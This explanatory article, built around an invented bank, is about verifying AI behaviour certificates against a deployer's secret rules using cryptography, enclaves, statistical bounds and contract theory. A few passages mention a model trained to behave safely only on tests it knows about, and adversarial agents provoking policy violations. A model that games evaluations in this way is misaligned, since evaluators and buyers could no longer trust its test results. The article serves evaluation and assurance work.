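# Checking an AI provider's behaviour certificate against a deployer's confidential policy

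## The provider, the deployer and what each keeps secret

Often one organisation, the provider, develops an AI model and another, the deployer, puts it to use under its own rules, for example to answer customers' questions. The provider can publish a public policy on how its model should behave and back it with a behaviour certificate. This is a signed statement that a named version of the model meets stated rules, and it includes the evidence and its limits. Sometimes a third-party auditor tests the model or confirms the provider's evidence. The deployer may also have a private policy that it shows to nobody, including the provider. It then has to decide whether the certificate is enough for that policy, and how to check the rest when neither side will show the other its files. Model evaluators, cryptographers, hardware engineers and lawyers have each worked on parts of this problem.

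### An invented bank and its three rules

The following case is invented, and it recurs throughout. A bank wants to use a provider's model to answer customers in its app. The provider has issued a behaviour certificate. The bank's private policy has three rules:

- R1: the model discloses personal data in at most 0.5% of its responses.
- R2: the model never tells customers that their account is under fraud review.
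- R3: the model never states the amount above which the bank applies extra checks to a transaction.

R1 limits the violation rate, which is the share of responses that break a rule over a stated distribution of prompts. R2 and R3 allow no failures. Each rule also needs a judge, either a person or another model, to decide whether a given response breaks it. This is harder than the wording of the rules suggests. If customers ask whether they are under review, for example, the model could answer "no" to those who are not and "I can't discuss that" to those who are. It would never say the forbidden sentence, but a customer who compared replies with a friend would learn whether they were under review.

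R2 goes further than US law. American banks may not reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report, the confidential notice that alerts the authorities to a possible crime. But FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued by the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau and four banking regulators, lists messages that would not typically break the law, such as telling a customer that a restriction on an account may relate to suspected fraud. It also advises banks to weigh such messages case by case, and a bank might reasonably not trust a chatbot with that judgement. British banks face greater legal risk. They commit the offence of "tipping off" if they tell someone about a report or a money-laundering investigation when that is likely to prejudice an investigation. The maximum sentence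 is two years' imprisonment, according to the Law Society's *Tipping off and prejudicing an investigation*. According to *Tipping off under POCA*, an August 2026 note from the law firm TLT, the Court of Appeal has observed that disclosure to the target is inherently likely to prejudice an investigation, and prosecutors need not show that it actually did.

### Why the bank hides its rules

The most obvious reason to keep a rule like R3 secret is that people who know it can evade it. A similar public rule requires US banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. FinCEN's *Notice to Customers* gives the example of John, who has $15,000 in cash from selling his truck and deposits it in two halves on the same day, with different employees, hoping to avoid the report. Splitting sums like this is an offence called structuring, yet it "remains one of the most commonly reported suspected crimes",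 according to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use. The bank's internal threshold has no such law behind it, so only secrecy protects it. *ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026), a draft standard for software agents on the Ethereum blockchain, makes the general point that "a published fraud rule is a published evasion guide". Its example is the corporate expense card, where the card network applies fraud rules to every purchase without showing them to cardholders or merchants.

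All that explains why the bank hides R3 from customers. One reason to hide it from the provider too is that confidential data can leak. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites the case of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that left a database of over a million log entries, including chat histories, open to anyone without a password. The provider presumably also sells to the bank's competitors.

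The other argument is that a test can become uninformative once the provider has seen it. Suppose the bank sends the provider 500 test questions for R2, and the provider, in good faith, adds them to its training data. The model now passes all 500 but may still fail a new question worded differently, so the bank learns very little from the test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the possibility that a developer could deliberately train its model to behave safely only on the tests it knows about. Accidental leaks can also make a test unreliable. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite earlier research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models, and other work in which such leaks inflated scores, more so for larger models. They think even contracts and promises to keep no logs could fail to prevent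 an inadvertent leak.

The same thing happens with people. *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini, 2025) cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Its example is the English health service, which tied hospital funding to performance metrics. Hospitals reorganised themselves around the metrics, and at the Mid Staffordshire trust the pursuit of financial targets led to the neglect of patients. Henzinger and colleagues take this as a reason to hide the measure from whoever is being measured.

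Outsiders can also learn about an organisation from its rules. After a data breach, a claimant's lawyer would want to know that the bank had decided in advance to accept a 0.5% disclosure rate. A rival could read the threshold in R3 as a sign of how much fraud the bank is prepared to absorb. Fatonie and colleagues object separately that publishing a ruleset leaks the operator's "commercial and compliance posture".

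These reasons apply more strongly to some of the three rules than to others. Anyone could guess that a bank has something like R2. In R1 only the number is sensitive, while in R3 the amount is the whole secret. Secrecy also has a drawback, since a provider that does not know a rule cannot train the model to follow it or accept liability for breaking it. Lawyers tend to favour disclosure. Mayer Brown (2026), in *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”*, advises banks to write an AI agent's limits into the provider's contract in terms that a test can check, including the exact threshold at which the agent must stop and ask a person. That may well be the better course for R1, but for R3 it would disclose the amount the bank wants to protect.

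### What the provider hides

The provider guards its model's weights most closely. These are the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves, and anyone who copies them has the model. Trask and colleagues cite the capital that weights represent, their value as intellectual property and the harm others might do with them. Some evaluators receive weights for high-stakes safety tests, usually through a close relationship with the developer. But Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a test secret. Providers also protect their inference code, the software that uses the weights to turn a question into an answer, because it can contain trade secrets.

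If the provider published its weights, the bank could avoid most of the difficulty by downloading the model and testing it on its own machines. With a proprietary model, the bank normally has to send its questions to the provider's servers, where they arrive in plain text. A batch of questions about transaction limits would reveal fairly clearly what the bank worries about. The leak can continue after launch, because a provider that hosts the model can read any threshold the bank writes into the model's instructions. To prevent this, the bank has to run the model somewhere the provider cannot read, or leave the amount out of the instructions and check for it with its own filter.

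Detailed test results are the provider's third secret. A provider may publish a violation rate but withhold the prompts and responses behind it. Some of the reasons are legitimate, since a list of questions the model failed would help attackers, and publishing the questions would spoil them for the next test. But a buyer who sees only the published rate cannot tell how the provider arrived at it. Trask and colleagues cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models by users' votes, in which one leading lab had tested 27 private variants and published the top scorer.

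Bank supervisors know about this gap. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued in April 2026, acknowledges that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but still counts validating the vendor's product as an important part of managing the risk. The guidance is not binding, and a footnote excludes generative AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, addressed generative AI in a separate framework in November 2026, which Mayer Brown describes as adding no new supervisory expectations. Even so, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that examiners want lenders to show the guardrails that limit how their models behave. The invented bank could hardly do so with the provider's certificate alone,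 since the certificate has no entry for R2 or R3.

### Four tools

Four techniques let people establish facts about data that they cannot see.

A commitment is a short value that fixes hidden data so that its owner cannot change it later. It works like a football prediction sealed in an envelope and left with a friend until after the match. In software, the commitment is usually a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard function computes from the data. Changing one character of the data changes the hash. A hash alone does not hide data that can be guessed. If the bank published only a hash of the amount in R3, anyone could hash every whole-dollar figure up to a million and look for a match, which takes a computer seconds. To prevent this, the bank adds a salt, a long random string, to the data before hashing.

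A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Ann wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, differ in colour, without telling him which is which. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or not, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, Ann could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty right answers therefore convince him that the balls differ, but he still does not know which one is red. Cryptographers build similar proofs for statements about data. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* applies the idea to an AI system that assesses an employee's fitness for duty from medical records. The aim is to convince the employer that the records support the conclusion without revealing anything else about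 them.

Two-party computation lets two parties compute a result from secret inputs without showing them to each other. In the classic example, the millionaires' problem, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. They exchange encrypted messages in a fixed order and learn only who is richer. The bank has the same problem, with the provider's measured violation rate and its own 0.5% limit in place of the fortunes. Henzinger and colleagues work with a variant, private function evaluation, in which one side keeps the calculation itself secret. Their monitor checks a system against a rule that the system's operator never sees, and receives one bit per round indicating whether the system has kept to the rule so far. The guarantee assumes that both sides follow the protocol, though they may study the messages afterwards for clues.

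An enclave is hardware-isolated memory that the machine's operator cannot read. The chip encrypts this memory with a temporary key. In attestation, the chip identifies the software the enclave is running by signing a hash of it, using secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The millionaires could use an enclave too. As Trask and colleagues describe it, both would read the program, check that the signed hash matches it, send in their balances and wait for the answer, after which the enclave would delete everything and shut down. They would still have to trust that the chip's secrets have not leaked and that the manufacturer and the cloud company are not colluding against them. Attestation only identifies the software, so somebody has to read the program to know that it does not copy the data out.

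### Four situations

Which of these tools the bank needs, if any, depends on what evidence already exists and who may see it.

Sometimes the bank can check its rule using the published certificate alone. Suppose the provider certifies that its model discloses personal data in at most 0.2% of responses. If the certificate defines personal data as the bank does, and the provider tested on prompts like those the bank's customers will type, then R1 holds, within the statistical limits of the test. The bank should try this comparison first because it needs no cryptography and reveals nothing. It should not ask the provider whether the rate is below 0.5%, because the question would reveal the bank's threshold.

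In other cases the evidence exists but is confidential. Suppose the certificate promises only "at most 1%", while the provider's internal tests suggest a much lower figure that it does not want to publish. R1 is then an uncovered rule, a private rule that the certificate neither establishes nor contradicts. An auditor whom both sides trust could compare the provider's figure with the bank's limit and report whether the figure is below it. Two-party computation could make the same comparison without an auditor. The provider could also give a zero-knowledge proof that its results meet the limit, but an ordinary proof of that kind would require the bank to reveal the limit first.

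R2 and R3 are uncovered for a different reason. They concern the bank's own procedures, so the provider has probably never tested them, and there is no confidential file to consult. Checking them means putting new, secret questions to a secret model. *TRUCE* (2024) describes two ways to do this: give the model and the test to a trusted third party, or send both, encrypted, into an enclave. *Attestable Audits* (2025) extends the enclave method so that people who later use the model can check that it is the one that was tested. In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported a live run with a proprietary model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on unpublished prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons. They believe it is the first to protect one organisation's frontier-class weights and another's closed test at the same time. The prompts covered general hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks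 and self-harm, rather than anything like a bank's fraud procedures.

Finally, the deployer may have to convince an outsider that it applied its secret rules. A supervisor can usually read the bank's rules in confidence, but a business partner who wants to know that the bank screened every conversation cannot, and the bank's word is weak evidence. Fatonie and colleagues observe that a bare "allowed" from an unseen system is indistinguishable from an arbitrary signature. Under their draft standard, the owner of the rules commits to them and attaches to each approval a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rules produced it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a funding agency hides its scoring rubric from applicants, who would otherwise write to it, and perhaps from the model's provider, while auditors confirm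 that the agency used the configuration it declared. Such checks usually give a pass or fail on whether the owner applied the hidden rules. A bank that committed to a fraud policy that flags nobody could pass every time, and Fatonie and colleagues forbid implementers to treat a pass as evidence that the rules are any good.

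## What a behaviour certificate states

Suppose the provider sends the bank a certificate about personal data, the subject of R1. The bank can use it only if the provider has written down which model it tested, on which questions, and who marked the answers. A complete certificate needs eight entries, which might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version and configuration | Version 4.2, identified by a hash of its weights, with standard safeguards and settings |
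| Rule | Section 3.1 of the public policy, May 2026 text: the model does not disclose personal data about anyone but the user |
| Prompt distribution | Random draws from a described pool of customer-service questions |
| Judge | A named classifier, with the share of violations it misses |
| Tests and failures | 3,000 tests, 0 failures |
| Bound | Violation rate of at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence |
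| Signer | The provider, or an auditor that repeated the tests |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2027, or earlier if the model or its configuration changes |

### Model, rule, prompts and judge

The first entry needs to give the model's configuration as well as its name, because a provider can run the same weights under different settings. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Fable has extra safeguards against certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so a test of one could mislead a buyer of the other. Temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, also matters. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) asked one model the same question many times at two temperatures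 and got no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, can also change its behaviour abruptly. Chan's post for the research organisation GovAI, *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, cites the chatbot Grok, which made frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025 after an unauthorised change to its system prompt.

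The rule needs a date because providers rewrite their policies. OpenAI tests its older models against the current text of its public policy, the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) attributes part of the older models' lower scores to changes in the text since OpenAI trained them.

A violation rate means little unless the reader knows what questions the model was asked. A model that never leaks personal data when customers ask about opening hours may leak it often when somebody claims to be the account holder's husband. The provider therefore has to describe its pool of questions and draw the test questions from it at random. Only the bank can judge whether that pool resembles what its customers will type.

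The result also depends on who judges the answers. Nazeri and colleagues used lists of forbidden words in three of their experiments. In one, they asked a model which Python packages they could use to hack a neighbour's Wi-Fi. Their judge counted any answer that named Scapy, an ordinary networking package, as harmful, even if the answer began by warning that such hacking is illegal. A language model is a more discerning judge, but providers often use their own. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published guidelines, using each developer's model as the judge, and still found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. They regard passing this test as the minimum a buyer should expect.

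The provider can correct for violations that the judge misses. If the judge catches 80% of the violations in a set that people have already labelled, a limit of 0.1% on the rate of violations it reports becomes a limit of 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 0.125%, on the rate of actual violations. This assumes that the judge catches the same share on the test questions.

The signature shows who issued the certificate and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the tests were fair or that the model answering the bank's customers is the one the provider tested. The certificate needs an expiry date because people keep finding new ways to trick a model, and the provider could not have tested for them in advance.

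### From test results to a bound

The 3,000 clean tests do not show that the violation rate is zero, only that it is probably low. The bound puts a number on this. Call the true violation rate p. One random test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, the chance of 3,000 passes in a row would be less than one in a trillion. If p were one in a million, the run would be almost certain. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

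(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 tests it is about 0.1%. R1 allows 0.5%, for which 598 clean tests would have been enough.

The 95% confidence level describes the method, not any single certificate. A provider that used the method many times would state a limit below the true rate at most one time in twenty. If it certified 100 rules at once, it should expect up to five of the limits to be too low.

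Most real tests produce some failures, and the Clopper–Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to them. Its upper limit is the violation rate at which a test would produce that many failures or fewer only 5% of the time. Suppose that 8 of the 3,000 responses, or 0.27%, disclosed personal data. The upper limit is then 0.48%, just low enough to establish R1. With a ninth failure, the observed rate would be only 0.3%, but the upper limit would be 0.52%, which is too high to establish R1.

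Many researchers, including Nazeri and colleagues, also report a lower limit and split the 5% between the two ends. For eight failures, that gives an interval from 0.12% to 0.52%, so the tests that established R1 with only an upper limit no longer do. Both methods are valid, but the provider has to state which one it used and should choose before it sees the results.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and that the provider ran them once. If the provider made its 3,000 questions by rewording 30 originals 100 times each, and the model treats all versions of a question alike, it has in effect run 30 tests, and the limit is nearly 10%. Repeating the whole test until it comes out clean is worse. A model with a violation rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of a clean run in one attempt, but a 64% chance of at least one clean run in twenty.

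R2 and R3 allow no failures, and no number of tests can establish that there will be none. Establishing a limit of one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Under the 0.1% limit, an app that answered 100,000 such questions a month could still break the rule 100 times each month.

### Software that computes the bounds

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain et al., 2025) introduces a small programming language for writing such tests. A Lumos program sets the number of tests and the confidence level, then describes how to draw a random prompt, send it to the model and pass the response to a judge. One short program therefore covers several of the eight entries, and anyone with access to the model can rerun it. To keep the tests independent, the paper requires a judge that has no memory of earlier tests and does not change partway through.

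A certificate can be worthless if its prompt distribution is vague. In one experiment, Qwen2-VL, a model that reads images, judged whether a right turn was possible in 200 simulated road scenes. The correct answer was always yes. The model answered correctly 83.2% of the time in clear weather (interval 78% to 88%), but only 6.0% of the time in heavy rain (interval 3% to 10%). A useful certificate for "right turns" would have needed to specify the weather.

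Tests like these cover only the answers that the model happened to give. But a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so anyone who can read those probabilities can calculate how likely a whole response is without generating it. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explore the possible responses to a prompt from the most likely downwards, give each finished one to the judge, and add up the probabilities. Suppose responses that make up 70% of the total probability have passed and responses that make up 10% have failed. The chance that the model follows the rule on that prompt then lies between 70% and 90%, whatever the other 20% contains. These limits are certain for that prompt and judge, with no 5% risk of error, and the user can stop the search at any point.

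Wadhwa and colleagues tested this method on five models with public weights, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. They called a prompt risky if the model would break the rule more than 10% of the time. On the toxic-language task, they proved that 279 of the 300 prompts were risky for Llama 3.3 70B, while a sampling method with the same computing budget proved it for 34. Each prompt took about two minutes.

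The bank, however, wants proof that a model behaves well, which is harder to get. For Qwen3 4B, one of the better models on the same task, the average lower and upper bounds were 68% and 91%, so more than a fifth of the probability was unexplored. To show that a single prompt meets a 0.5% failure limit, the search would have to confirm that responses accounting for 99.5% of the probability pass. The responses were also at most 32 tokens long, shorter than most answers a bank's customers would get, and the computation needed grows with length. The method also needs token probabilities, so a provider could run it on its own model, but the bank could not run it through an ordinary online service.

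To cover many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts at random, examine each one with BEAVER and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval from the counts. Chaudhary and colleagues combined the two tools in a similar way, using prompts that tried to trick a model into revealing private email addresses. For Qwen3 4B, the chance of keeping an address private was between 52% and 76% when they counted every possible response, and between 94% and 99% when they tested one response per prompt. They attribute the gap to the model's settings, since the one-response test covers only its default way of choosing words. The higher range may be right for a bank whose app fixes those settings, but not for somebody releasing the weights.

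Nazeri and colleagues also search through possible responses, but they compute only a lower limit on the chance of a violation. They asked Llama 3.2 3B for the best ways to rob a bank and proved that, at one setting, the chance of a harmful answer was at least one in 750,000. Sampling with the same budget gave a range of 0 to 10%. A lower limit can refute a certificate but cannot support one. The result is also a reason to distrust any certificate that promises "never", since, as they point out, training makes harmful answers rare but seldom reduces their probability to exactly zero.

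### Proofs about single actions

For models that take actions as well as answer questions, one kind of certificate covers a single action and involves no statistics. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes writing the rule the action must satisfy as a logical formula and translating it into arithmetic, so that the rule holds exactly when an expression equals zero. "Equals" becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

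Suppose a bank lets an agent issue a refund only if the amount r equals the original charge c and the money goes to the account that paid. If a is the number of the account that paid and b is the number of the account receiving the refund, the two conditions can be combined into the expression (r − c)² + (a − b)². Neither square can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both conditions hold. For an $80 charge, refunding $80 to the right account gives 0, and refunding $90 to that account gives 100. The agent attaches a short cryptographic proof that the sum is zero, and the payment system rejects the refund if the proof fails.

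Gabbay's certificate identifies the rule, the action, the public data, the key for checking the proof and the proof itself. It needs no prompt distribution because it covers only that action. The certificate is still a proposal, and the remaining work Gabbay lists includes measuring the resources the proofs require and finding ways to audit the rules.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) reports an experiment in which the proof checker Lean examined each action of an agent loop on a test file system before the action ran. The checker blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil had planted, short of the 95% target, while a simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. It blocked no legitimate actions. It missed the other unsafe actions because the formal rules did not cover them, so a valid proof can still let through an action that the rules' author would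 have wanted to stop.

A rule like "be honest" cannot be handled this way because nobody knows how to write it as a formula. Suppose the model tells a customer that a new card will arrive on Tuesday. Whether that is honest depends on the post and on what the model had grounds to believe, neither of which is a quantity a program can compare. Koomullil separates "computational" verification, which shows that an output meets a stated specification, from "semantic" verification, which would show that it is correct about the world, and attempts only the first. One substitute is to check each claim in an answer against a set of documents. Koomullil's version caught every contradiction planted in a public set of questions, but wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. It also relies on other AI models to split the answer into claims and match them to the evidence, so it again depends on an AI judge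 that makes errors.

Only part of R3 is easy for a program to check. If the bank's threshold were $8,000, a program could prove that a response does not contain "8,000". It could not so easily rule out "eight thousand", or a "yes" to a customer who asks whether $7,900 would go through without extra checks.

### What providers publish now

Providers publish figures on how well their models follow their own policies, but these don't include all eight of the certificate entries above. OpenAI's figures include several. Guo and Wolfe describe its test, which uses 596 prompts to cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking marked each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87% and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. GPT-5 Thinking, which had the highest score of the six models, was also the judge. This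 may not indicate bias, but an auditor would want to repeat the test with another judge.

No prompt distribution is specified. Researchers wrote the prompts, with help from models, to cover every clause, so the results cannot bound the violation rate. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously because they do not reflect how often each situation comes up in real use. There are also fewer than three prompts per clause. Even if the prompts were random draws, three tests without a violation would only show, with 95% confidence, that the model breaks a clause at most 63% of the time.

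*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's public policy, acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the text and promises that the company will be open about this, for example in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For one such card, in April 2026, Anthropic had a model construct test scenarios from 40 areas of the constitution and scored the results on 15 dimensions from −3 to +3, according to *Constitutional Adherence*, a third party's summary. A score on that scale cannot be converted into a violation rate. In June Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had improved on its predecessor in constitutional adherence, but a buyer cannot learn from this how closely the model follows the constitution.

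OpenAI made a similar comparison in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, Sol. OpenAI later added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, an outside study, reports violation rates. It splits Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, then uses an AI agent to try to provoke violations over several turns of conversation. On Anthropic's constitution, the rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. The agent was deliberately provoking violations, so a bank cannot read these rates as the share of ordinary customer conversations that would go wrong.

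Chan finds that it is often unclear whether a provider has tested a given rule at all. Chan's example is the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, which covers destructive actions on data but does not make clear whether the provider tested that the model pauses for approval when it should. Chan wants providers to report, for every behaviour in the policy, either a test result or the reason there is none, and to keep publishing results and serious violations after release.

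That would supply much of what a certificate needs, but Chan sees drawbacks. A buyer may not know how to interpret the difference between 95% and 98% adherence, and providers under pressure to score well might make their rules vaguer or drop the difficult ones. Providers would still withhold sensitive details, but Chan expects that they can redact less in documents sent to a client than in published ones, so the bank may learn more from a confidential request than from the public system card.

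## When a public certificate covers a private rule

A greenhouse owner buying a pump faces a simpler version of the bank's decision. Suppose the manufacturer guarantees at least 10 litres a minute when the water is between 0 and 40 °C. If the greenhouse needs 8 litres a minute and its water stays between 5 and 30 °C, the guarantee is enough. It is not enough for a greenhouse that needs 12 litres a minute, or for one that pumps water at 60 °C, because the manufacturer promises nothing at that temperature. Engineers who build cars and aircraft from other companies' parts have an exact condition for this comparison, and it also works for behaviour certificates.

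### The coverage condition

Engineers write such a guarantee as an assume-guarantee contract, a pair made up of the assumptions A and the guarantees G. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, present these contracts as a way for a company and its suppliers to exchange exact specifications. A and G are both sets. For a language model, each member of a set is one complete conversation, with its settings, prompts and responses. A contains the conversations that meet the provider's test conditions, and G contains those in which the model does what the provider promised. Let A′ and G′ be the deployer's own conditions and rule. The certificate covers the rule if

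A′ ⊆ A and G ∩ A′ ⊆ G′

The sign ⊆ means "lies entirely within", and ∩ means the overlap of two sets. A′ ⊆ A means the provider's conditions cover every conversation the deployer expects. G ∩ A′ ⊆ G′ means whenever the model does what the provider promised in one of those conversations, it also follows the deployer's rule.

The provider's guarantee only has to be strong enough in the deployer's own situation, which is why A′ appears in the second formula. Suppose the provider guarantees that the model replies in the language of the question, and the bank needs replies in English. The guarantee alone is not enough, because a French question would get a French reply. It is enough if the app accepts only English questions.

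The condition is a shortened form of the one used in *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023), a software tool for calculating with contracts. The full form requires A′ ⊆ A and G ∪ ¬A ⊆ G′ ∪ ¬A′, where ∪ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The extra terms, ¬A and ¬A′, are there because a supplier owes nothing when the customer breaks the assumptions. The right-hand side contains every conversation outside A′, so only conversations inside A′ can violate the second requirement. If A′ lies within A, no conversation inside A′ belongs to ¬A or ¬A′, and the second requirement reduces to G ∩ A′ ⊆ G′.

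A comparison between a certificate and a private rule can have three outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | Both parts of the condition hold | The provider guarantees that the model never gives investment advice. The bank needs it never to recommend particular shares. |
| Contradicted | In some situation that both sides expect, every response that keeps the promise breaks the rule | The provider guarantees that the model admits to being an AI when a user asks. The bank wants it to insist that it is a human called Emma. |
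| Uncovered | The certificate neither establishes nor contradicts the rule | The provider has tested for leaks of personal data. The bank wants to keep fraud reviews secret. |

If the certificate contradicts a rule, the bank has to change the rule or choose another model, since further tests could not help.

The example certificate does not cover R2 or R3. In it, the provider promises that the model does not disclose personal data about anyone but the user. A fraud review of the customer's own account is information about the user, so a model could keep this promise in every conversation and still tell every customer under review about the review. The amount in R3 isn't personal data. Even if the provider had tested R2 word for word, a violation rate could not cover it, because the bank allows no failures.

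### What remains to be shown

Contract theory also has a way to calculate the gap that an uncovered rule leaves. The operation is called the quotient, and engineers use it when they have bought some of the parts for a product and need to specify the missing one. For a private rule and a certificate, the missing part has this contract:

- It may assume A′ ∩ G, that is, the deployer's conditions and a model that keeps the provider's promise.
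- It must guarantee G′ ∩ A, that is, the deployer's rule and the provider's test conditions.

For R2, the missing part could be a filter between the model and the customer. Its design can assume that the bank has its usual customers and that the model does not leak other people's data. The filter must ensure that no reply reveals a fraud review and that the model keeps running under the conditions in which the provider tested it. The bank could easily forget the second requirement. If its engineers rewrite the model's system prompt or change its temperature to make the filter work better, the certificate may no longer apply.

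*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) uses the quotient in this way for a simulated warehouse robot that has to reach a dock while staying at least 0.40 m from a worker who crosses its path. Damera and colleagues fixed most of the robot's software and had a language model write the controller for speed and steering. The robot's perception software locates people accurately only while the robot turns slowly. A controller could therefore perform its own task correctly but turn the robot too fast for it to locate the worker accurately. Ordinary unit tests cannot reveal this problem, because they replace the perception software with an ideal stand-in that works at any speed. Computing the controller's specification as a quotient automatically adds the limit on turning speed.

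The quotient applies when the bank adds something to the model. If the bank wants more evidence about the model itself, it needs the operation that Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli call implication. This gives the weakest second certificate that would cover the rule when combined with the first. The second certificate has to hold in all of the bank's conditions that the first leaves out, and exclude responses that keep the first certificate's promise but break the bank's rule. For R2, the second certificate would have to establish almost all of the rule itself, since almost any reply that reveals a fraud review keeps the promise about other people's data. The bank could get that evidence by running secret tests on the model inside an enclave.

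### R1 and the bank's own customers

R1 limits a rate, so the bank also has to consider how often each kind of prompt occurs. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) attaches a probability distribution over inputs to each contract. A customer can ask a supplier for a part that works in 90% of runs, given that the inputs follow that distribution. In this theory, one contract can replace another only if their distributions agree on the inputs they share. The bank's customers will not send the same mix of prompts as the provider's test pool contains, so the bank has to work out how much the difference could matter.

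Sort the prompts into kinds. For each kind, let q be its share of the test pool, p its share of the bank's traffic, and v the rate at which the model breaks the rule on it. The violation rate in the test is the sum of q × v over all kinds, and the violation rate in the app is the sum of p × v. If no kind is more than r times as common in the bank's traffic as in the test pool, then p is at most r × q for every kind, and so

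violation rate in the app ≤ r × violation rate in the test

The provider's 3,000 clean tests gave an upper limit of 0.0998%, or about 0.1%. If r is 5, the limit for the app is 0.499% and the certificate covers R1. If r is 6, the limit is 0.599% and the certificate no longer shows that the model keeps to R1, although it may still do so.

The app's rate can reach this limit. Suppose that 2% of the test prompts came from people asking about someone else's account, such as a husband who wants his wife's balance, and that the model leaks data only to them. An overall rate of 0.0998% then means it leaks in about 5% of those cases. If such questions make up 10% of the bank's traffic, the rate in the app is 0.499%.

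The provider could make its certificate more useful by reporting results for each kind of prompt and running more tests on the risky kinds. Suppose it ran 600 tests with questions about other people's accounts and 2,400 with other prompts, all without a failure. The upper limits on the failure rates would be 0.50% and 0.12%. Weighted by the bank's shares of 10% and 90%, they give a combined limit of about 0.16%, well below the limit in R1. The confidence drops from 95% to at least 90%, because each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

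The same arithmetic can show that a certificate contradicts R1. If 60 of the 3,000 tests had failed, the 95% interval for the failure rate in testing would begin at about 1.5%. If every kind of prompt were at least half as common in the bank's traffic as in the test pool, the failure rate in the app would be at least 0.75%.

All of this assumes that the provider drew its test prompts independently. It also assumes that the model behaves in the app as it did in the test, which is doubtful if the bank uses a different system prompt. The provider's judge also has to match the bank's policy. If the bank counts the last four digits of a card number as personal data and the judge does not, the provider's zero failures might not be zero under that policy. The kinds of prompt have to be narrow enough too. "Questions about accounts" might make up 30% of both pools, but the provider's could mostly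 be about opening an account and the bank's mostly from people suspicious of their spouses.

The bank often cannot put a limit on r. Before launch it has only call-centre records and guesses about its traffic. If customers ask a kind of question that the provider never tested, r is infinite, however rare the question. The bank can allow for a few such prompts by assuming that the model fails on all of them. If they make up 0.1% of traffic, and r is 3 for the rest, the limit for the app is 0.1% + 0.299%, or 0.399%, which is still low enough for R1. At 0.3% of traffic, the limit is 0.599% and the certificate does not cover R1.

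Attackers are harder to allow for because they look for the kind of prompt that works and then send it repeatedly, so last month's traffic is a poor guide to next month's. For ordinary customers, a bank that cannot limit r can treat R1 as uncovered by the certificate and test the model on a random sample of prompts from the bank's own traffic, which makes r equal to 1.

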